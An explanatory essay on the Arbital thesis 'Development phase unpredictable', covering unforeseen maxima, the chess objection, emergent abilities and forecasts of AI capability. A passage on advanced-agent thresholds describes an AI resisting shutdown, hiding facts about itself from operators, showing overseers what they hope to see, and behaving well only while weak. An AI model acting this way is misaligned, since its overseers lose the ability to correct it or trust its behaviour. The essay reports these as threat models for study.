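# The Arbital thesis "Development phase unpredictable"

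## What the Arbital page claims, and what it leaves unsaid about timing

"Development phase unpredictable" is a term from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in April 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The term describes safety problems that depend on some property of a finished AI that the developers cannot predict during the development phase, when they are still designing, training and testing the system and have not yet used it at full capability.

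The term could also be read to mean that developers cannot tell *when* an AI will become dangerous. The Arbital page does not make this claim, which needs different evidence.

### The page and its history

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that for most of its history worked on the mathematical theory of safe advanced AI. It has since moved towards policy. Most of the 2025 papers on its publications list concern governance, and one proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's.

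Alexei Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018) describes the website's early history. Yudkowsky proposed the project to Andreev, a programmer, in the summer of 2014, and Andreev started work in January 2015. They wanted a better Wikipedia, with AI safety as its main subject. In April, the month the page dates from, Andreev was showing a few people an early version, though he recalls there wasn't much to look at. MIRI's private trial began only at the end of that year, and for many more months Yudkowsky was the only person there who used the site. So the page is a working note from a time when Arbital had one regular author and hardly any readers.

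The project ended in 2017, and Andreev arranged to hand the software to MIRI. The old site grew slow and stopped accepting new accounts. In February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, worked with MIRI to copy the public pages to the forum (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, 2025). The team also published a list of the 38 entries it considered the best reading, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025). The list includes neither "Development phase unpredictable" nor the page about its one example.

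Yudkowsky last edited the three-sentence page on 28 April 2015. In *Development phase unpredictable*, Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that several proposed problems in "advanced safety" are hard because they depend on some property of a mature agent that is difficult to predict "at the time we are designing, teaching, or testing the agent". The second sentence introduces the label "development phase unpredictable", and the third gives an example, the unforeseen maximum, which is also the page's only child page. In *Advanced safety*, Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) apply that term to a proposal that succeeds, or fails safely, when the AI becomes much smarter than its developers.

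"Alleged" or "allegedly" occurs three times in the first two sentences. This looks more like a habit of the site than a special doubt about this thesis, since Yudkowsky and alexei hedge their own definition in the same way. Still, the hedging means the page asserts very little. It names a reason people give for thinking certain problems are hard, but it contains no general argument that the reason is sound, only whatever argument the example provides.

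### The unforeseen maximum

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* opens with a case in which someone tells an AI to produce smiles, expecting it to do so by making people happy. The AI finds that it can produce far more smiles by turning all the matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces. The page then breaks the mistake into steps.

Let $U$ be the goal that the designers give the AI, and $V$ their own standard of what is good. A policy $\pi$ is a plan of action, and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$ is the score on $U$ that one should expect if the AI follows it. The designers go through the set of policies they can think of, $\Pi_N$, and look for the one with the highest expected score. They find $\pi_1$:

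$$\underset{\pi_i \in \Pi_N}{\operatorname{argmax}} \ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_i] = \pi_1$$

They also judge that $\pi_1$ would be good by their own standard $V$. An AI that maximises $U$ will probably do $\pi_1$, they reason, so building one is a fine idea. The AI, however, searches a different and wider set, $\Pi_M$. That set contains $\pi_1$, and it also contains a policy $\pi_0$ that never occurred to the designers and that scores higher:

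$$\underset{\pi_k \in \Pi_M}{\operatorname{argmax}} \ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_k] = \pi_0$$

The trouble comes if $\pi_0$ is much worse than $\pi_1$ by the designers' own values:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1]$$

The designers ranked their own options correctly, and the AI maximised exactly what they asked it to, so nothing in this sequence is a malfunction.

Only the middle formula involves unpredictability. To know $\pi_0$ in advance, the designers would have to search $\Pi_M$ as widely as the AI does, and they can't. The last formula is a separate claim about values, since someone could accept that the AI's choice will be a surprise and still expect a pleasant one. Arbital argues against expecting a pleasant surprise because human values are complicated and outcomes get worse quickly as they move away from what people want, so the outcome that best satisfies a simple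 goal won't be the one people want. The page compares this to a search for a 1,000-byte program that prints something close to the text of *Hamlet*, which one shouldn't expect to succeed.

The page's real-life example comes from the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, proposed there that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to maximise the gain in compression of its sensory data over time. The idea has some appeal because understanding something partly means finding a shorter description of it. Schmidhuber thought that an AI with this goal would do science and create art. But in the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that it would build objects that encrypt long, regular streams of 1s and 0s with a random secret key and later reveal the key.

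Some made-up figures show how the AI would gain from this. Take a stream of a million 1s under strong encryption. Without the key, the stream looks random, and the AI needs about a million bits to store it. Once the AI has the key, which is a few hundred bits long, it can store the same stream as "a million 1s, under this key" plus a short decryption program. This saves nearly a million bits, and the AI can repeat it as often as its hardware allows, so it gains compression faster than any scientific discovery would allow.

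The table puts invented scores on the case.

| Option | Did the designers think of it? | Score on U (compression gain) | Score on V (the designers' values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do science | yes | 60 | 80 |
| Make art | yes | 50 | 70 |
| Record static | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Encrypt regular streams, then reveal the keys | no | 1,000 | 0 |

Among the first three rows, science scores highest on U and also happens to score highest on V. Adding the fourth row changes none of their scores, but the fourth row now scores highest on U and is worthless on V.

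Schmidhuber's talk is decent evidence that an expert can miss such an option. It is weaker evidence that nobody can find the option during development, because Yudkowsky found it within minutes of hearing the goal. For the thesis to hold, such options must be nearly unforeseeable, not just unforeseen. Arbital explains the miss psychologically. When people ask how an AI might reach a goal, they search for normal ways that they would also like, so they overlook ways that are both strange and bad. A designer can partly correct for this by asking hostile colleagues, but that doesn't help when the colleagues miss the option too.

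How likely that is depends on how much of the space people can cover. If an AI can choose among 1,000,000 options, exactly one of which has the highest score on $U$, and the designers have examined 1,000 of them at random, there is a 99.9% chance that they missed the highest-scoring option. The highest-scoring option they examined will rank, on average, about 1,000th of the million.

The calculation assumes that the designers' sample is random with respect to $U$, but real designers look for options that score well, which improves their odds of including the maximum. They also look for options that are normal and attractive, which could make their odds worse than random if the true maximum is strange. The figure doesn't measure how much better the maximum scores than the best option in the sample. This difference is small where scores level off near the top, but enormous in the compression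 case.

Forbidding a bad option once someone has found it may not help much. Arbital warns that the next-highest option will often be very similar. If Schmidhuber's AI may not use encryption, it can build a device that emits digits from a pseudo-random generator and later reveals the starting number. Other remedies try to bring $\Pi_M$ nearer to $\Pi_N$ or to weaken the search. Designers might permit only policies close to those that people have approved, give the AI tasks of limited scope, have it imitate a person, build it to stop at a good enough score rather than maximize, or have it learn its goal from data instead of writing the goal by hand. Arbital cautions that limited tasks, good-enough scores and learned goals are each insufficient alone.

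### The chess objection

People can often predict the result of a process without predicting its steps. A spectator who could never guess a grandmaster's moves can still bet safely on the grandmaster against a novice. Unpredictable strategies therefore may not seem like a major obstacle to safety.

Yudkowsky himself makes the best version of this point in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, which uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were not that good at chess, so they had given up the ability to predict its moves, but they still knew that it would steer towards winning positions.

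A thought experiment on the same page separates predicting a chess program's moves from predicting who will win. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal option. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you might give each 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its move by drawing from your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is bad news when Deep Blue makes it, because the move probably has a strength you missed, but good news when RandomBlue makes it.

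This answers the objection because the spectator has predicted only a high score on $U$. In chess, $U$ is winning, and spectators don't care what the final position looks like, so predicting $U$ is enough. We can predict just as confidently that Schmidhuber's AI will achieve a huge compression gain, but we can't infer from that whether there will be any science or art. Greater capability makes the prediction about $U$ safer, but not the prediction about $V$, unless someone has shown that the two go together.

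The chess argument narrows the thesis slightly. Yudkowsky wrote that developers cannot predict which "real-world strategy or outcome state" will maximise the goal. This is true of the outcome's details, but developers can predict that the outcome will score high on $U$. Some strategies are also predictable. Energy and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so an observer may be more confident that a capable AI will gather them than about what it will use them for. In a small closed domain, the thesis fails completely. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) points out that a perfect tic-tac-toe player cannot surprise someone who knows the game, at least while the player cannot act outside it.

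The thesis also applies more widely than the chess case suggests, because the AI need not be smarter than its designers. An AI that is less competent overall may still surprise them by searching a part of the search space that people find hard to search. Yudkowsky interprets most anecdotes about AI programs finding odd solutions this way.

A reader's comment under Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a shorter statement of the chess point, points out that a patient person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations on paper. But that person would be running the program slowly, which doesn't help someone who wants to know what it will do before running it. The thesis concerns practical limits and doesn't require prediction to be impossible in principle. A later paper, *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), goes further and presents unpredictability as a formal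 impossibility result. It quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers".

### Conduct and timing

Yudkowsky's page makes a claim about conduct, which is that developers cannot predict which strategy or outcome a mature AI will choose. It does not make the claim about timing, which is that developers cannot predict when an AI will cross a threshold of dangerous capability. The page's phrase about designing, teaching and testing specifies when someone makes the forecast. They are trying to forecast a property of the agent once it has matured, and the page does not discuss when that will happen. Its title is easy to misread as saying that the development phase itself is unpredictable.

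Someone can accept either claim without accepting the other. A developer might know to the month when a system will outperform every human engineer, but not what it will then build. It is also possible to predict what a system will do after crossing a threshold without knowing when it will get there, as in Arbital's best-known example of a threshold.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists abilities that could make an AI an "advanced agent", meaning one capable enough that alignment problems arise. In the page's example, two abilities together would lead an AI to resist being switched off. The first is strategic awareness, which means the AI knows that it runs on a computer, that the computer has an off-switch, and that it will achieve less of its goal if someone uses the switch. The second is planning across domains. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can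 study the other's work and make a better dam with a honeycomb structure. An AI that plans across domains can link facts about its own hardware to facts about networks and people, and reason backwards from a goal through all of them. Developers have little reason to worry about the switch until the AI has both abilities. Yudkowsky (2017) gives the condition more briefly in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he writes that the AI must know that it has an off-switch and that pressing it would keep it from its other goals.

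Here the conduct is predictable, at least in kind. An AI with some goal and these two abilities will by default have a reason to avoid shutdown, and one can say so years ahead. The date is what remains open. Other entries on the list have the same form, pairing an ability with the problem that starts there:

| Ability | Problem that begins with it |
|---|---|
| Strategic awareness and planning across domains | The AI has a reason to prevent its own shutdown |
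| Modelling other agents | The AI has a reason to hide facts about itself from its operators |
| Realistic models of human psychology | The AI can work out what its operators hope to see and show them that |
| Capability well beyond the range that developers tested | Good behaviour in tests may not carry over |

The last row describes what Yudkowsky calls a context disaster, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and badly once it has more ability or options.

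Arbital lists cognitive thresholds to predict which real-world abilities, and therefore which alignment issues, each one leads to, but it gives no dates. It also doesn't present the thresholds as warning signs, since developers may need to have a solution by the time an AI reaches one.

Some of Yudkowsky's remarks bear on how visible a crossing would be. According to Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an AI could acquire that awareness by being taught the relevant facts by its programmers, by picking them up through a general ability to learn, or by improving itself until it was general enough to learn them. Programmers who deliberately teach an AI about its off-switch know when they did so, but in the other two cases nobody chooses the moment. The page also describes the algorithms of its day as nowhere near representing the big picture in a useful way. As far as knowledge goes,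 that judgement is out of date, because large language models learn from their training text, without anyone having to set out to teach them, that programs like them run on computers and that people can turn those computers off.

Yudkowsky's remarks on speed come closer to the claim about timing. He had argued for years that AI might improve very rapidly, notably in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, much of it on that question, which MIRI republished as a book in 2013. Arbital lists several conditions that would make rapid gains likely: the AI's methods work better with more hardware, and it is running on far less than people could supply; it understands internet security well enough to obtain computing power for itself; and its programmers are rapidly making its algorithms more efficient. The AI might then cross several thresholds in quick succession, leaving people little time to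 respond to any of them. Yudkowsky returned to rapid improvement in *AGI Ruin* (2022), citing AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

Speed and unpredictability are different, though. An ability that doubles every week is easy to forecast, while one that grows slowly may cross a threshold at an unpredictable time if nobody knows where the threshold lies. Most of the conditions that Arbital lists are facts that developers could check during development, so they would be grounds for *expecting* rapid gains. AlphaZero likewise shows that progress need not pause at the human level, but not that nobody could have forecast when it would pass that level.

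Only one clause, in Arbital's *Context disaster*, plainly goes further. The page considers the suggestion that developers could watch an AI while it is weak and let only well-behaved systems grow strong, and it lists ways this filter might fail. One is that the AI "could gain in capability unexpectedly quickly" and so become strong without having passed the test. The page presents this claim about timing as a possibility and gives no argument for it. The evidence people now cite for it, mainly emergent abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, came later.

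A forecast of timing also needs a definite threshold. Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* describes AIs that behave nicely until they reach "some threshold level of cognitive ability", but doesn't specify the level. A reader commented there that nobody had clearly described a state of capability in which poor understanding of self-referential reasoning, one of MIRI's research topics, would lead to catastrophe. The off-switch threshold is more definite, because developers can test whether a model knows that it can be switched off and whether its plans take that into account.

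## Why abilities can appear abruptly, and when this can be predicted

To predict when a model will cross a definite threshold, such as being able to break into a company's network without human help, developers have to extrapolate from the models they already have. They can do this fairly well for pretraining loss. A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), but particular abilities improve less regularly.

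*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion, so the task alone does not determine the size at which an ability appears. On a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Google's much larger PaLM model later scored above chance without the redesign they had proposed.

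### Scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed many of the jumps to the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{20}$. The loss on each token is $-\ln p$.

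| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens expected in 20 | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom, per-token accuracy rises by about a quarter, while the score on whole answers rises about seventyfold. The three researchers acknowledge that real tokens aren't independent, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

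A test may also have too few questions to register small successes. At $p = 0.6$, a model gets about one answer in 27,000 entirely right, so it would most likely score zero on a test of a few hundred questions. Schaeffer and colleagues checked both effects with GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives a point for choosing the right option in a multiple-choice question.

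Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, but they considered this an incomplete explanation because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label. However, multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. With four options, a model can raise its probability on the right one from 10% to 24% and gain nothing, then gain a full point at 26%. For LaMDA, the jumps on such tests disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

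In other tests, switching to a continuous metric did not remove the jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at different points in pretraining on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, and on its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Accuracy, Brier score and the probability of the correct option all began to improve only once pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. Metrics that give partial credit can also mislead. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong token, but it is off by 7,000.

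Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. This goes further than the paper, which accepts that some emergent abilities may be real. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei has argued that for abilities like arithmetic only the right answer counts. Many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing in the same way. An attacker who needs 20 steps to break into a network and completes 18 of them has not broken in. For such tasks the relevant figures are in the last column of the table, and they rise just as steeply whatever measure researchers plot.

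The metric argument gives developers a way to forecast that rise. They can measure success on single steps, where progress is gradual, and calculate the chance of completing the whole task. But a small error in the per-step estimate becomes a large one in the result. If they expect the next model to manage 95% per step and it manages 97%, its chance of completing 20 steps is 54% instead of 36%. They also need to know which steps the task requires, and a model that notices its own mistakes will do better than calculated. A model with 90% success per step that repairs half its mistakes reaches 95%, which raises its chance of completing 20 steps from 12% to 36%. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are "still unpredictable", because the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will show a jump, or when.

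### Circuits that form during training

Scoring cannot explain a jump that appears on a continuous measure while a single model trains. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found such jumps in Pythia, a family of public language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size. Those ten had different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random starting values. In one task the model saw a sequence of digits, then the same sequence without its last digit, and had to supply the missing digit.

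Models of the same size learned to do this at widely different points in training. All ten models with 160 million parameters succeeded, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models learned sooner on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned. The researchers also tracked the probability that a model gave to the right digit, which can rise by any amount and so has no built-in threshold. It stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, at most 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000.

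They then looked for what had changed inside the model. A transformer, the usual design for language models, contains many attention heads, each of which selects the earlier tokens the model draws on at a given point. The digit task needs at least two kinds of head, which are of little use separately. One attends to the token just before, and another finds the earlier occurrence of the sequence and copies what came next. Before the jump, the heads they examined spread their attention roughly evenly. After it, those heads had the required patterns. When the researchers transplanted the patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the later copy of the model into the earlier one, the earlier copy recovered most of the missing performance.

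This helps explain how the pretraining loss can stay smooth, since it averages over everything in the text and any one skill affects only a small part of it. Suppose a model picks up 10,000 skills at different moments, each of which removes one ten-thousandth of the avoidable loss. The total will look like a smooth curve even though the model learns each skill in a single jump. Eric Michaud and colleagues had proposed such a theory earlier, and Baherwani and colleagues see their own results as support for it.

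Random seeds also complicate forecasts from smaller models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. As size grew, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Developers usually train one model per size, so they are likely to see an abrupt change. They may also wrongly conclude from one failure that models of that size can't learn the task, because some seeds succeeded at sizes where most failed. The same split appeared when the researchers randomised the last layers of a language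 model with 500 million parameters and retrained 80 copies of it, but a version three times as large relearned the task every time.

A developer might still be able to predict an ability by watching its circuit form. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on 30 two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language with identical settings but different seeds. The ability was induction, which means detecting a repeated passage and copying what followed it last time. Induction depends on a previous-token head, like the one in the Pythia task. Howe's rule raised an alarm when a measure of that head's development passed a fixed level.

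The models acquired induction in almost exactly the order in which the alarms had gone off (the rank correlation was 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of training. An alarm based on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but its median warning was 50 steps, so it detected the jump as it was happening. The first model acquired induction at step 5,650 and the last at step 7,400, so guessing the midpoint for every model would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. Howe's forecasts were much more precise, with intervals 300 steps wide that contained the true moment for all 15 models in the test group. The same rule then gave correct intervals for all 10 models with a wider design, and for 9 out of 10 that learned a different artificial language.

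To check for false alarms, Howe trained "blocked" models that could not acquire induction, either because they had only one layer or because their training text never repeated. The rule raised no alarms on these. Howe then designed a "trap" language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained 10 blocked models on it. The rule gave 10 false alarms. Howe had also specified a stricter rule in advance, which additionally required early signs of induction in the model's behaviour. It gave no false alarms in the trap language, and a median warning of 1,900 steps for the models that acquired induction.

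Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the appearance of induction, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps after the alarm would have failed. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule that induction appears at about 1.19 times the step number of the alarm, and this rule held for all five models in a further test.

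Howe's experiment shows that an abrupt ability can be predictable if someone knows what to measure. But it covers only tiny models and one ability, and researchers had already identified that ability's precursor. Nobody has a comparable precursor for most of the abilities that worry developers. A company also trains its largest model only once, so it doesn't have dozens of sister models or blocked versions it could use to calibrate an alarm. The Pythia results have similar limits, since all the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary.

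### Predicting abilities from loss and from smaller models

Without a known precursor, developers can try to predict abilities from the loss or from small models. Some recent attempts have worked well. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes and training strategies all fell on a single curve when the researchers plotted average benchmark performance against loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 training datasets in which small models made five benchmarks over 80% predictable, using 0.01% of the target model's computation. However, that experiment was about choosing the best dataset for a larger model, which is easier than predicting when an ability will appear.

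Other results are discouraging. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to allow extrapolation. Some of the other 28 showed sudden breakthroughs, but on others models got worse as loss fell, or the results were noisy or had no trend. Modest differences in set-up could change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance improved steadily as loss fell in one study, but rose and fell in another that offered fewer answer choices and differed in other details.

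Models with the same loss can also differ in ability. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports this for a range of openly available language models. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that chemistry models' loss fell steadily with scale, while their usefulness on particular tasks varied widely.

Differences in training data probably account for some of this disagreement. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on evidence that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when they have equal loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore use loss to judge whether two models will perform alike. This doesn't show what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached, and Lourie and colleagues accept that abilities may be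 hard to predict even when models with equal loss have equal abilities.

Average scores over many tasks are more predictable than scores on individual tasks, according to earlier studies that *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reviews. This helps a company that wants to know whether its next model will be better overall, but is less useful to someone worried about one dangerous ability, which may depend on only one task or a few.

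### Gains after training

All these forecasts rely on tests to reveal what a model can do. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, criticise the literature on emergent abilities from the perspective of complex-systems research. Researchers who claim that an ability has suddenly appeared assume that it is new and general, not a product of memorised text or shortcuts; that simpler models lack it; and that nobody could have expected it from the training data and the model's size. Krakauer and colleagues argue that no one has conclusively verified any of these assumptions. They would reserve "emergence" for cases in which a system reorganises so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules.

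The Pythia study comes closer to that standard than a graph of test scores, because it ties the jump to a change inside the model. For timing, however, the word matters less than the assumption that simpler models lack the ability. If a smaller model had the ability but the test failed to bring it out, that model crossed the threshold before anyone noticed.

Prompting can make this difference. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model is prompted to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Anyone who tested a model of that size before the technique existed would have underestimated the model, and experiments on small models would have suggested that the technique was useless.

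A finished model can also do better with more computation at run time, for instance by reasoning for longer or making more attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this in *More compute, more capability* (2026) by giving AI agents larger budgets of tokens. The agents solved around 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The institute also estimated how long a cyber task, measured in human working time, the best models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

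The larger budget also made recent progress look about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A forecast based on tests with small token budgets would therefore start too low and rise too slowly. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

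James Tillman of Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) that early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, probably stopped improving once they had used as much computation on a task as they ever did in training, so evaluators could test up to that point and stop. Since about the end of 2025, some models seem to keep improving well beyond it. The evidence for the leading companies' models is circumstantial, because the companies don't publish how much computation their training tasks used, but Tillman cites an open experiment on competition mathematics. The models in it could use up to about 24,000 tokens per problem in training. One that reasoned in the standard way gained nothing from a larger allowance after training, but one that had learned to work in short chunks and discard most of its earlier reasoning was still improving at 128,000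 tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators replace single scores with curves that show performance at each level of run-time computation. Noam Brown recommends the same in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. His proposal also covers scaffolds, meaning software that gives a model tools or memory, and methods that make several models work together. If a curve is still rising when the evaluators' money runs out, the last score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Tillman expects that evaluators will be able to rule out dangerous abilities only below a stated budget, and that they will afford large budgets in only a few important areas. As the price of each token falls, more users will be able to afford more computation than the original test used, so a model can cross a capability threshold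 after its release without further training.

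## How well people have forecast benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities

Yudkowsky himself made the claim about timing in a 2017 essay, which argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. A fire alarm, he wrote, is useful mainly because it lets everyone leave the building without fear of looking foolish. He predicted that no sign of approaching AGI would have this effect, because experts would keep disputing the signs until AGI existed.

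The essay also argued that even the people building a technology often misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky concluded that confident predictions about timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. These two examples don't show how common such mistakes are, because people remember famous mistakes better than forecasts that came true.

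At a conference where several prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he also asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60%, and within months a new one reached about 70%. Language models got to about 90% in 2019, so the prediction was probably right, but only narrowly. The dishwasher prediction is harder to judge because nobody specified how many dishes the robot had to put away, or in which kitchens.

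Longer-range forecasts looked worse. Yudkowsky cited a survey in which Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would outperform people. Researchers asked when all *occupations* could be automated gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply gave a 50% chance within 44. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the first group gave later dates because they had already been asked when a series of individual occupations could be automated. Even so, the answers differed by 77 years depending on the wording of the question, so the researchers can't have been relying on much of a model of progress.

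### Mathematics and exam questions, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, and the first forecasts closed on 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
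| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The outcomes on the first two fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast.

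Nearly all of the MATH gain came from one model, Google's Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Google released the result on the day the forecasts closed. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The measured error depends heavily on the closing date when a single release can bring several years of expected progress.

The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several groups' forecasts with his own, which he had published in July 2022. The best MATH score a year later, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score fell at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside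 their range.

Steinhardt also examined a tournament run by Karger and colleagues, which compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with a strong record on questions of all kinds. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. The best score passed 55% by June 2023. The superforecasters had failed to anticipate Minerva, and Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better simply because they heard of it in time. He also acknowledged two oversights that pushed his own forecast in opposite directions. He had forgotten that later models would train on more data, and that the next record-holder might have had less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva.

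Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Its review cites an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people run by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect rapid progress. The starting scores below include results from OpenAI's o3 model where it had set a new record.

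| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
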